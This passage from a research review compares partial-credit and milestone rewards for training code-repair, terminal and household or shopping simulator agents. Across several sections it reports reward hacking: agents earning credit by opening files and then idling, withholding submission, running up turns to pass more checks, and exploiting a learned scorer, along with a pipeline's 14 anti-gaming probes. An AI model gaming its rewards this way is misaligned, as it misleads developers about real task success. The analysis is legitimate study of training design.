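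VeRPO gives a test more weight when few attempts pass it, so a patch can score higher because it is rarer. This matters more in repair than in contests. In the example with 98 old tests and two target tests, applying the formula to the four final patches gives the partial repair 0.74 and the unchanged code 0.35. If three attempts had made the partial repair and only one had left the code unchanged, the partial repair would score 0.26 and the unchanged code 0.74. The rarer patch scores higher in the first case for its new repair and in the second for leaving an old behavior intact. CodeLift counts identical patches only once when it sets the weights, so the two patches tie in both cases.

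### Similarity to the reference patch

Wei and colleagues introduced text similarity as a reward for repository repair in February 2025. They also tested a reward given only for an exact match, but it stayed near zero during training because even a correct repair rarely reproduces the reference character for character. The continuous similarity score gave the model something to learn from, and that version reached a repair score of 34.8.

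This comparison favors partial credit because exact match is a much stricter target than passing the tests. A correct patch with different variable names gets full reward from tests but none from exact match. The ablation therefore does not show that similarity is better than a test-based outcome reward. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage correct repairs that differ from the reference. Their model also wrote each repair in one step, without working through a repository as an agent.

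*Nemotron-Cascade* scores how close a generated patch is in meaning to the reference patch by prompting Kimi-Dev-72B, a 72-billion-parameter coding model, to answer whether the two are similar. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "yes". A patch that leaves the code unchanged gets 0, which removes the incentive to do nothing, and a patch that cannot be parsed gets −1. This stage of training raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 33.3% to 38.5%. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses this reward because running thousands of separate test environments is expensive, so the reward is most attractive where tests are missing or too expensive to run.

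### Credit for finding the fault

An agent has to find the faulty code before it can repair it, and a failed attempt may still have found it. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards finding the right files, treating those changed by the reference patch as relevant. An agent gets a fifth of the credit for a file when its path appears in search results and the rest when the agent opens it. Repeated visits earn no further credit, and a failed command earns nothing.

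A second score tracks the tests after each edit:

Φ = p − 0.1 × [any old test broken] − 0.5b

where p is the fraction of target tests fixed, b is the fraction of old tests broken, and the bracket equals 1 if at least one old test is broken and 0 otherwise. The partial repair in the running example scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 × 3/98, or about 0.38, while unchanged code scores 0. Here, too, one repaired test outweighs three broken ones.

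The reward for each action is the change in the two scores, weighted 0.05 for finding files and 0.2 for tests. An agent that breaks something and repairs it loses credit and then regains it. Earlier actions receive a smaller share of later gains, so a search that leads to a good edit also gets some credit. To avoid slowing the agent down, the edits are replayed and tested in parallel in a second copy of the repository, which added an average of about two seconds per attempt.

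Cui and colleagues add this credit to the RLOO advantage from the outcome reward without comparing it across the group. Even if every attempt fails in the same way, the actions that opened the right file become more likely, whereas a comparison within the group would give no signal. However, an agent can also get a little credit for opening the right file and then doing nothing. The small weight on the credit limits that incentive. Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements on issue repair and on writing whole repositories.

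In *DeRL-SWE*, a 2026 study, the reward for choosing a code location is the success rate of the model's repairs there. The model follows a fixed two-step process, first naming the code to change and then writing a repair. Training starts with repair alone, and the model is told the correct location. In the next stage, the model proposes locations itself and writes several repairs for each one. With eight repairs per location, a location gets a reward of 0.25 if two pass and 0 if none do.

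This avoids treating the files in the reference patch as the only right answer, but it gives no credit for a correct location if every repair fails. Training the repair step first makes that less likely. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 47.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 61.8% when a selection step chose among several patches. Those scores are for the whole recipe, so they do not show how much the separate credit for location contributed.

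Guidance for each stage of a repair can come from a teacher model instead of a reward. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and also has it imitate a teacher that sees part of the answer. The teacher sees which files and lines the correct repair changes while the agent searches, the fail-to-pass tests while the agent reproduces the bug, and the patch itself only while the agent edits. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.6% to 16.4%, compared with 10.4% for GRPO alone and 12.4% for a version whose teacher saw the full patch throughout. Matching the guidance to the stage therefore seems to help a weak agent. But a milestone reward for the same stages might achieve much less, because the teacher guides every word the agent writes, which provides far more information than a score for opening the right file.

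## Long terminal workflows with checked intermediate states

In code repair, partial credit usually has to estimate progress from tests written to check a finished patch. Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, avoid this by generating each task from its solution, so the grader can compare the agent's files with the correct ones at every stage. Their dataset, TEV-GYM, contains 1,170 of these command-line tasks. If inaccurate scores are the main problem with partial credit, it should work well here. In the team's one comparison with the outcome reward, training with partial credit used fewer resources and raised the average benchmark score, but the best version solved only one more benchmark task out of 18.

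### Tasks built backward from the answer

In one task, the agent must turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database with two accompanying reports. A program generates the correct customers, products and transactions, writes them to ordinary files, and then damages the files, for example by duplicating some entries and deleting others. It records the damage and uses only kinds that an agent can undo from the files it sees. The agent receives the damaged files, and the undamaged data serve as the answer key.

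Once a developer has written such a program, each new task takes about 30 seconds of processor time and no calls to a language model. The method needs tasks with a computable right answer, so Hu and colleagues left out open-ended tasks, such as improving an existing program, and tasks that depend on live services.

The tasks are long compared with those in other training sets. A typical one has six stages and 12 input files. Gemini 3.6 Flash took a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt and succeeded 29% of the time. An untrained Qwen3.8-27B, given one attempt at each task, passed 3.2% of them. In 52% of its attempts, it used up its 65,536-token context before submitting anything.

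### How the progress score works

Each task has a list of milestones, typically eight. In the warehouse task, they include a readable database, correct tables, correct links between the tables and correct totals. A milestone v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. After every turn, the grader compares the agent's files with the answer key and gives each milestone a score between 0 and 1. It then lowers that score to the lowest one among the milestone's prerequisites, including indirect ones. With c̃_v as the lowered score, the progress of workspace s is

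Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s)

Suppose a simpler task has three milestones: a sales table, links from sales to customers, and monthly totals. The links require the sales table, and the totals require the links.

| State of the files | Sales table (weight 0.4) | Links (0.3) | Totals (0.3) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sales table is right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| The whole sales table is right | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
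| The agent overwrites the sales table with bad data | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without the cap, the first row would score 0.74, because the agent would get credit for links and totals that depend on a half-wrong table. The third row shows that an agent loses credit when it destroys finished work. The score depends only on the files, so two agents that produce the same files in different ways get the same score.

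To see how often progress differs within a group, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model attempt 12 versions of the warehouse task, eight times each before training and eight times each after it. All 192 attempts earned an outcome reward of 0, so none of the 24 groups would have provided a training signal. Progress scores differed within every group, so all 24 could have provided one. This is a higher rate than in code repair, where CodeLift recovered roughly half of the zero-signal groups, but all 24 groups come from a single type of task.

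### A pass always earns more than a failure

The reward for a whole attempt is

R = 1[pass] + 0.25 Φ(s_T)

where s_T is the final state of the files and 1[pass] equals 1 if the agent submits its work and a strict checker accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The trainer pays the progress part turn by turn, as 0.25 times the change in Φ. In the example above, completing the sales table earns 0.11, and overwriting it costs 0.235.

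Work that passes the checker always has a progress score of 1, so a pass earns 1.25. A failed attempt earns at most 0.25. An agent that could choose the outcome of each attempt would therefore always choose to pass.

Real agents succeed only some of the time, and for them the objective has changed, because the reward for final progress does not cancel out as it would in potential-based shaping. If an agent passes with probability p and its failed attempts have average progress φ, its expected reward is

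1.25p + 0.25(1 − p)φ

An agent that passes 5% of the time and otherwise nearly finishes (φ = 0.9) has an expected reward of 0.28, compared with 0.21 for one that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves little (φ = 0.1). Training would favor the first agent, although it succeeds a third as often. The paper proves that such a reversal can happen only when the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This limit rules out few reversals for a model that starts near 3%, since most of the policies it could move to early in training have success rates within 20 points of each other.

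### Checks against gaming

Before admitting a task, the pipeline tries 14 ways of earning credit without doing the work. These include submitting empty files, copying the input, writing a minimal file in the right format, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, and searching for the hidden answer key. All 14 must get 0 on both the progress score and the final check. Leaving the files untouched must also get 0, unlike in the code-repair tasks, where unchanged code still passed most of the tests.

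Other checks test the graders for errors. If the pipeline damages the part of the output that a reward component measures, that component's score must fall. The progress score must rise to 1 along a reference solution and drop when the pipeline undoes finished work. Two independently written solvers must produce identical output, and harmless changes to a correct output must not change its grade. The solvers, the final checker and the progress scorer share no code, so a bug in one does not automatically affect the others.

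These precautions go well beyond those in most training sets, but they cover only the strategies that the developers thought of. A model in training makes thousands of attempts and may find one they missed. The probes also can't detect an agent that does honest work but never submits it.

### The 9B ablation

To compare rewards, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 264 of the easiest tasks. Each update used eight tasks with 24 attempts at each, and the trainer replaced any zero-signal group with a new one. They then tested the models on ALE-CM, a set of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Each model made five attempts per task, and each attempt received a score between 0 and 1.

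The runs differed in what the trainer paid for and in how it compared the turns of an attempt with those of other attempts.

| Training reward | Comparison of turns | Mean score | Mean of best of 5 | pass@1 | pass@5 | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Outcome reward only | One advantage for the whole attempt | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
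| Outcome plus changes in progress | Pooled over all turns | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
| Outcome plus direct payment for high-progress states | Same turn number | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Outcome plus changes in progress (the full method) | Same turn number | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.0 |

The full method's clearest gain is in computation, with each update taking 46% fewer GPU-hours than an update with the outcome reward, most likely because the trainer discards fewer groups. The outcome-reward run did not improve on the untrained model, even though every update contained eight groups with a signal. Since the researchers compare the runs only on ALE-CM, the outcome-reward run may have learned its training tasks without getting better at these harder ones.

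Full success barely improved. With 18 tasks, a pass@5 of 0.06 means one solved task and 0.11 means two. The untrained model and three of the four trained ones scored 0.06 on both pass@5 and pass@1. A pass@1 of 0.06 is five successes in 90 attempts, so each of these models solved one task on all five attempts. The full method solved one more task, in mathematics or science, on one or two of its five attempts. This could easily be luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a second task on each attempt would solve it at least once in five attempts 23% of the time.

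The rise in mean score from 0.25 to 0.29 is better evidence, because it uses the partial scores on all 18 tasks. Two more outcome-reward runs, with tasks or checkers written by GPT-5.6, scored 0.24 and 0.23, while all three runs with progress rewards scored between 0.28 and 0.29. Worse training data in the two extra runs may explain part of this gap, and the listed settings give a single random seed. The mean score also counts partial credit, so it can rise even when the agent finishes no more tasks. With the full method, the mean rose from 0.07 to 0.14 on mathematics and science tasks but fell from 0.59 to 0.56 on coding and systems tasks.

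### Reward and normalization changed together

The full method differs from the outcome-reward run both in its reward and in comparing each turn only with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. The turn-by-turn comparison matters because the trainer credits each turn with all the reward from that turn onward, and that total shrinks as the agent makes progress.

Suppose an attempt's progress rises from 0 to 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90 over three turns, and the attempt then fails. The turns get credit of 0.225, 0.160 and 0.053. If the other attempts look similar, the average credit over all turns is about 0.15. Comparing every turn with that average gives the third turn a negative advantage, even though it raised progress from 0.69 to 0.90. Comparing it only with other third turns removes this bias but can introduce another. An agent that finished most of its work early has little credit left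 to gain by turn three, so its third turn may look worse than a slower agent's.

Comparing the pooled run with the outcome-reward run gives the best available estimate of what progress rewards added by themselves, since neither run compares turns by number. The pooled run has a mean score of 0.28, up from 0.25 in the outcome-reward run, and uses about a third fewer GPU-hours per step. Both pass rates are unchanged. An outcome-reward run that compared turns by number would show whether this normalization helps without progress rewards.

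### Attempts that never reach submission

The run with direct rewards bases the reward after every turn on the agent's current level of progress, rather than on the change in progress. Suppose an agent has reached 0.69 and spends the next 20 turns rereading files. Rewarding changes gives those turns nothing, while the direct reward gives each of them 0.69. Submitting incomplete work earns the same 0.69 as another idle turn, so the agent has little incentive to submit until the work can pass.

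This version also credits each turn only with its own immediate reward. Reading the input files at the start gets no credit, even if it makes later progress possible, while a pointless check near the end gets plenty. Hu and colleagues report that rewarding turns directly produced longer attempts and that more of them ran out of context before submission, though they do not say how many more. The run still tied for the best mean score, so the longer attempts did not visibly reduce partial performance on the benchmark.

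Rewarding changes reduces the incentive to linger but doesn't teach the agent to submit. In one group of eight warehouse attempts by the trained 27-billion-parameter model, two submitted an incomplete database and five ran out of context. The eighth built a correct database but never submitted it, and earned 0.25, probably the highest reward in the group. Until an attempt submits work that passes and earns the extra reward of 1, the model has no example of a rewarded submission to learn from.

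### The missing comparison at 27B

Hu and colleagues say that the shaped reward's advantage over the outcome reward is larger for the 27-billion-parameter model, "where shaped reward trains to complete a single optimizer step". This wording appears garbled and probably means that the outcome-reward run could not collect enough useful groups for even one update, but the paper gives no score, running time or count of discarded groups for such a run.

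A failure that complete would be surprising if success were spread evenly over the tasks. At a 3.2% success rate, 54% of groups of 24 attempts would contain at least one success, so the trainer would need only about 15 groups to find the eight useful ones for a single update. If the successes came from one task in ten, it would need about 80 groups, or 1,920 long attempts. That could make training impractical, but a larger budget or a better choice of tasks might solve the problem.

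After training with the progress reward, the 27-billion-parameter model improved its pass@1 on ALE-CM from 0.12 to 0.16 and solved five tasks at least once, up from three. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 shorter command-line tasks, its pass@1 rose from 76.4% to 79.4%. These gains show that the whole recipe works, but we can't attribute them to the progress score without an outcome-reward run for comparison. The training tasks may explain much of the improvement on ALE-CM, since the team designed them around the same seven subject areas, although it found no eight-word sequence that appeared in both the training and test tasks.

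### Test fractions on shorter terminal tasks

Other training sets for terminal agents rely on ordinary tests. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. This raised the share of its tasks that produced useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. Qwen3-8B's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7% after training on 560 tasks.

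Rewarding the fraction of tests passed can't reward inaction here, because Shen and colleagues reject any task in which a test passes before the agent acts. However, their main results include no matching run with the outcome reward. The share of tasks that could teach the model something rose from 49% to 86%, but the study does not show how much of the final improvement came from those additional tasks.

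*Endless Terminals* (2026) trained three models with only the outcome reward, and all three improved. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and this prediction replaces the comparison within a group. The simple reward may have been enough because the tasks are relatively easy. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash solves 83% of the *Endless Terminals* tasks at the first attempt, compared with 29% of their own tasks. TMAX, a collection of 14,601 tasks on which the same model scores 74%, also grades attempts as pass or fail.

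In *T1*, a Tencent report, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the two rewards. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. In two runs, the reward was the number of passed checks divided by 20, regardless of how many checks the task had. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Reward | Training tasks | Score before | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | TMAX | 43.8% | 47.2% |
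| Number of checks passed | 37,484 synthetic tasks | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Number of checks passed | 15,000 tasks selected for quality | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The gap is large, but the pass-or-fail run used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs do not isolate the effect of the reward. The rest of the training setup can also affect the score. A GRPO run with the same 15,000 tasks and the same count of checks scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% at step 10.

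Counting checks also gives an agent no extra reward for finishing a task. A perfect solution to the median task, which has four checks, earns 0.2, while passing half the checks on a 20-check task earns 0.5. The critic's predictions can correct for some of this difference between tasks, but the last check on a task still earns no more than the first.

The researchers found that this reward can encourage an agent to keep working just to pass more checks. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. In the main run with the larger model, it roughly doubled and then leveled off. On the benchmark, the trained agent averaged 94.4 turns per task, compared with 31.5 before training. Its success rate rose by about 20 points on medium tasks and 3 on hard ones. On six of the tasks it failed, it timed out after 164 to 473 turns. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon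 Terminal Tasks* (2026), which introduced the method that generated these training tasks, also reports that interactions lengthened as the reward rose, but associates the extra length with real progress.

Attempts can grow longer for reasons other than the reward. In one of the Tencent runs, the agent failed 98.3% of the time when it tried to summarize its full history, so it forgot finished work and repeated it. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would not have fixed the summaries.

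Long attempts can also drop out of training. To save time, the Tencent trainer starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest. In one step, it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. Cancelled attempts get no partial credit, and they come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, where partial credit can help most.

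## Milestones in household, shopping and text-game simulators

To check intermediate states in terminal work, Hu and colleagues had to write an answer key and a grader for each kind of task. A simulator already keeps track of its own small world, so a trainer can read milestones from it at almost no cost. Most of the experiments below use one or more of these four simulators, all of which describe the world to the agent in text:

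- TextWorld generates text adventure games in which the agent moves between rooms and handles objects to complete a quest.
- ALFWorld, built on TextWorld, sets six types of household task, such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge.
- WebShop is a mock online store with 1.18 million products, where the agent has to buy one that matches a written request.
- ScienceWorld asks for simple virtual experiments, such as measuring a melting point.

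The trainer can detect milestones without a judge because the simulator's own code makes every change in the world and reports it in a fixed form. In ALFWorld, a simple text pattern can match the message that the agent has picked up an apple. In WebShop, the trainer can see which page the agent has reached. ScienceWorld reports completed subgoals, and TextWorld has a built-in function that scores each step. The trainer can therefore be almost certain that the agent reached a milestone, but not that the milestone brought it closer to finishing the task.

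### Three reward densities in TextWorld

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often TextWorld gives a reward. In the same study, a repair agent on SWE-Gym improved far more with a reward for the fraction of tests passed than with the outcome reward. For the TextWorld experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 simple games and tested it on 100 others. The untrained model won 29% of the games.

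| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (only for finishing the game) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

More frequent rewards did not always improve results. With PPO, the middle density did not improve the model, while the highest density produced the best result in the table. With RLOO, the middle density helped, and raising it further added nothing. A developer who tested only the middle density would have concluded that partial credit prevents PPO from improving the model but works very well with RLOO.

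The 12-point drop under PPO could be luck, since two equally good agents would differ by at least that much on 100 games about 7% of the time. The 26-point gap between PPO and RLOO at the middle density is far too large to be that kind of luck. But Wang and Ammanabrolu report no repeated training runs, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. When they tuned a smaller model on other TextWorld games, its success rate ranged from 43% to 90% depending on the learning rates, the sampling temperature and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. One appendix lists the 43% configuration as the default for PPO, while another describes the 90% configuration as the basis for the experiments. Unsuitable settings could therefore explain the failure at the middle density just as well as the reward could.

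The algorithm also matters when the reward stays the same. On harder games with eight-step quests and only a final reward, PPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 1% to 59%, while RLOO ended at 0% and GRPO at 2%. A starting success rate of 1% therefore did not by itself make partial credit necessary.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, also studied small puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained pairs of cooperating agents with a team reward for the joint result and a local reward for each agent's role. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a pair trained with ordinary GRPO solved 30% of the Sokoban puzzles, while a pair trained with a variant called AT-GRPO solved 96% with the same reward functions. At every turn, AT-GRPO samples four actions for an agent from the same state, compares them, and carries out the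 one with the highest reward, so partial credit determines the agent's next action as well as how the model changes. The variant's advantage depends on the puzzle, since on a route-planning task ordinary GRPO scored 96% and AT-GRPO 93%. Training a single agent with GRPO and the same role-specific rewards raised its share of solved Sokoban puzzles only from 9% to 14%.

### Cutting attempts at milestones

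Like CodeLift's snapshots, the BEACON method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to keep useful actions from sharing the blame for a later failure. It gives separate credit to each stretch of an attempt.

1. Cut the attempt after every milestone. If the agent reached K milestones, this gives K completed segments and a remainder.
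2. Give each action in a completed segment the reward rₜ = Rγ^(tₖ − t), where t is the action's step number, tₖ is the step at which the agent reached milestone k, R is the milestone reward, and γ is 0.95. The action that reaches the milestone earns R, and earlier actions earn slightly less. Actions in the remainder earn nothing.
3. From each of these rewards, subtract the average reward per step in the same segment, taken over all attempts that reached that milestone. This gives the segment advantage.
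4. Add the ordinary GRPO advantage, which compares the final outcomes of whole attempts.

Suppose R is 1 and two attempts pick up the apple, one in two steps and the other in four. Their average rewards per step are 0.975 and 0.927, so the reference value is 0.951. In both attempts, the action that picks up the apple gets a segment advantage of +0.049. The first step of the slower attempt gets −0.094. These values don't depend on what happens later, so the model can learn to pick up the apple even if every attempt ends in failure.

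The next table gives ALFWorld success rates in percent. GiGPO is another method that learns only from final outcomes, but it also compares the actions that different attempts took in the same state. Short tasks need at most four steps when done perfectly, medium tasks five to seven, and long tasks more than seven.

| Model and method | Short | Medium | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 76.7 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 72.8 |
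| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 90.7 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BEACON | 96.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 84.1 | 79.7 | 64.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 93.6 | 91.8 | 79.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BEACON | 95.1 | 94.9 | 90.0 | 94.5 |

BEACON's lead over GRPO is largest on long tasks, at 39 points for the smaller model and 25 for the larger one. GiGPO, which doesn't use milestones, closes 26 of those 39 points, so much of the lead doesn't require them. The lead also doesn't grow steadily with task length, since for the smaller model it falls from 20 points on short tasks to 13 on medium ones.

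The long category also contains only one type of task, finding and moving two objects, so the result may reflect the task type more than its length. Wang and colleagues evaluated 128 attempts in total, so about 21 would be of this type if all six types were equally common. BEACON's 13-point lead over GiGPO on long tasks with the smaller model would then amount to about three attempts.

BEACON's clearest gain over GiGPO was on ScienceWorld, where the smaller model succeeded 45.3% of the time with BEACON, 25.8% with GiGPO and 21.1% with GRPO. On WebShop, the corresponding figures were 75.6%, 65.0% and 56.8%.

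BEACON also wastes fewer attempts. After 150 training iterations on ALFWorld, about 55% of GRPO's samples had an advantage near zero, compared with about 10% of BEACON's. The paper's headline figure, a rise in "effective sample utilization" from 23.7% to 82.0%, exaggerates the difference because it counts failed attempts under GRPO as useless. A failed attempt gets a negative advantage if another attempt in its group succeeds, so the model still learns from it.

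### How much the milestone reward adds

To separate the parts of BEACON, Wang and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with some of them changed or removed.

| Version | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Reward only for the action that reaches a milestone (γ = 0) | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal reward for every action in a completed segment (γ = 1) | 71.8% | 64.1% |
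| Full BEACON (γ = 0.95) | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the milestones ignored | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Cuts at five random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| No comparison of final outcomes | 23.4% | 67.9% |

The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of the milestone reward, with gains of 8.4 and 5.3 points over GRPO. Spreading some of the credit over earlier actions adds another 10.2 and 13.5 points. Cutting at random points helps very little, so most of the benefit depends on cutting at real milestones.

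With γ = 1, every action in a completed segment earns R, which is also the average that the formula subtracts, so all segment advantages are zero and BEACON should reduce to GRPO. The two methods' scores nearly match on ALFWorld but differ by 7.3 points on WebShop. Either the code departs from the published formula, or random variation between two runs of effectively the same method exceeded the 5.3 points credited to the milestone reward. All the runs used a single random seed.

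In the last row, which leaves out the comparison of final outcomes, the ALFWorld agent succeeded only 23.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that it learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. Another reason is that the formula compares an attempt only with others that reached the same milestone, so it gives no penalty for failing to reach the next one. Performance on WebShop fell much less, probably because moving through the store's pages in the right order nearly completes the purchase.

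### Partial credit for exploration only

An agent could also use partial credit to find successful attempts and then learn from them with the outcome reward. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the agent in a repeating cycle.

1. Copy the current agent and train the copy for three steps on partial credit.
2. Have the copy attempt a set of tasks, replace its partial scores with the final outcome rewards, and store the attempts.
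3. Return to the original agent and train it for three steps on outcome rewards. One eighth of each batch comes from the highest-scoring stored attempts, and the rest from the agent's own new attempts.
4. Discard the copy and the stored attempts, and start again with the updated agent.

The earlier warm-up experiments trained one model first on the fraction of tests passed and then on the outcome reward, so any bad habits from the first stage remained in its parameters. Here, only the copy trains on partial credit. Partial credit can still affect which attempts the main agent sees, but not whether they count as successes. The partial score can therefore be a less accurate measure of success, because it only has to lead the copy to some successes that the main agent would miss.

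Liu and colleagues get partial credit from a learned model instead of reading milestones from the simulator. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to score every step, so that the scores in an attempt add up to the attempt's final reward. When they trained a shopping agent on these scores alone, its average score kept climbing, but its success rate rose and then fell because the agent was learning to exploit the scoring model.

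The same scoring method helped when it was used only for exploration. The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with RSPO | WebShop | WebShop with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 ± 7.1 | 74.7 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 5.9 | 70.6 ± 4.3 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 ± 1.6 | 90.4 ± 1.2 | 67.4 ± 7.8 | 75.3 ± 3.9 |
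| PPO | 68.0 ± 7.5 | 76.6 ± 2.8 | 57.3 ± 4.6 | 69.3 ± 6.6 |

RSPO also scored higher in all six comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between seeds, but RSPO's higher score in all twelve comparisons is hard to explain by chance. GRPO's standard deviation of 7.1 on ALFWorld is also a reason for caution about BEACON's smaller differences, which come from single runs.

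Because of the extra exploration, one RSPO cycle generates 896 attempts under the published settings, while three steps of ordinary GRPO generate 384. To check whether the additional attempts explain the gain, Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure on WebShop but trained the copy on outcome rewards. That version reached 64.1%, no better than GRPO, compared with 70.6% for the version with partial credit. The 6.5-point difference is good evidence that partial credit changed what the copy found, though it remains uncertain with only three seeds. No run gave ordinary GRPO the same total number of attempts.

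Partial credit still has to be fairly accurate, even for exploration. In a separate set of WebShop runs, RSPO scored 66.4% and GRPO 61.7%. Adding moderate random noise to the step scores lowered RSPO to 64.1%, and stronger noise lowered it to 60.9%, which removed the benefit. Training the copy for five or ten steps per cycle instead of three also lowered RSPO's score to 61.7%, the same as GRPO's. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the copy learning to exploit the scoring model.

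The choice of stored attempts matters even more. When the trainer picked them at random instead of taking the best, success on WebShop fell to 12.8%, probably because most early attempts failed. The method is therefore limited by having nothing useful to store if the copy never succeeds.

### Milestones inferred from successful attempts

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, look for milestones in the attempts themselves, so no one has to define them in advance. Their method merges all the attempts at a task into a map of the states they visited. It builds on GraphGPO, which credits an action by how few steps separate the resulting state from a successful end. MileGPO treats any state on a successful attempt as a possible milestone and scores it by

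S = (p − p₀) + m + 0.25C

where p is the success rate of attempts that visited the state, p₀ is the success rate of the whole group, m is the share of successful attempts that visited the state, and C measures how well connected the state is. If p is below p₀, the first term is zero.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. A state that only those two reach has p − p₀ = 0.75 and m = 1. If C is 0.4, its score is 1.85. Every attempt visits the starting room, so reaching it doesn't help predict success, but it also has m = 1. If it is also the best-connected state, C is 1 and its score is 1.25, about two thirds as much. MileGPO therefore checks each milestone further. It raises the score if the step into the milestone brought the agent closer to the goal or worked better than other actions from the same state, and it lowers or removes the score if the milestone is poorly supported.

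Qian and colleagues tested what happens without these safeguards. The ALFWorld scores in the table are for household settings the agent did not see in training.

| Version | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| All milestones, equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

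Giving every milestone equal weight was slightly worse than using none. The losses are too small to prove harm, since 1.8 points on ALFWorld is two or three of the 134 test tasks, but the benefit of milestones clearly disappeared. Weighting the milestones restored the benefit on WebShop, while on ALFWorld only the full method beat GraphGPO. Each version had one training run, and the repeated tests measure only evaluation noise.

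One of the paper's examples shows how an inferred milestone can credit the wrong action. In two attempts, the agent searched for a green youth-size shirt under $40, but in the failed attempt it entered a price range of $40 to $50. MileGPO's weighting favors the search from the successful attempt, and the paper presents this as correcting the credit for a wrong price range. Yet both searches led to the same shirt, priced at $16.99. In the failed attempt, the agent bought it without selecting the youth fit, which it did select in the successful attempt, so the missing selection is more likely the cause of failure.

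Inferred milestones also can't help an agent that never succeeds, because the method finds them only in successful attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, the method can at most penalize states the agent keeps returning to. BEACON's milestones don't have this limitation, because the simulator reports them even when an attempt fails.

Qian and colleagues extended training to 300 steps because their baselines had not leveled off on the shorter schedule. With the longer training, GiGPO reached 90.2% on ALFWorld and 76.2% on WebShop without milestones, close to BEACON's 91.4% and 75.6% after 150 iterations. The scores are not directly comparable because the evaluations differ and the later study allowed more steps per attempt. Still, they suggest that part of BEACON's lead comes from faster learning, and that longer training with outcome rewards might have caught up.

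### From simulated kitchens to real work

Milestones are unusually easy to use in these simulators because different attempts at a task often reach the same states. In early GraphGPO training on ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of steps started from a state shared by attempts at the same task. GiGPO and MileGPO rely on this repetition, which is likely to be much rarer when agents write different code in a large repository.

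BEACON assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. This is reasonable when the milestone is picking up an apple, but less safe when it is making a failing test pass, because the same edit may have broken something else that no one notices until later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption weakens when resources or time limits carry over from one stage to the next, and that someone has to design a milestone detector for each environment.

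The tasks are also short. BEACON's training allowed 30 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, while the repair and terminal agents in earlier sections may run for a hundred turns. ScienceWorld tasks are longer, often needing more than 30 steps, but BEACON stopped those attempts at 30 too. Some of these tasks may therefore have been impossible to finish during training, which would make credit for subgoals look especially valuable.

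The models were small. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training, so much of its improvement may have come from learning the simulator's commands and routines. The larger model gained less from RSPO on average, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its ability to find varied solutions without help.

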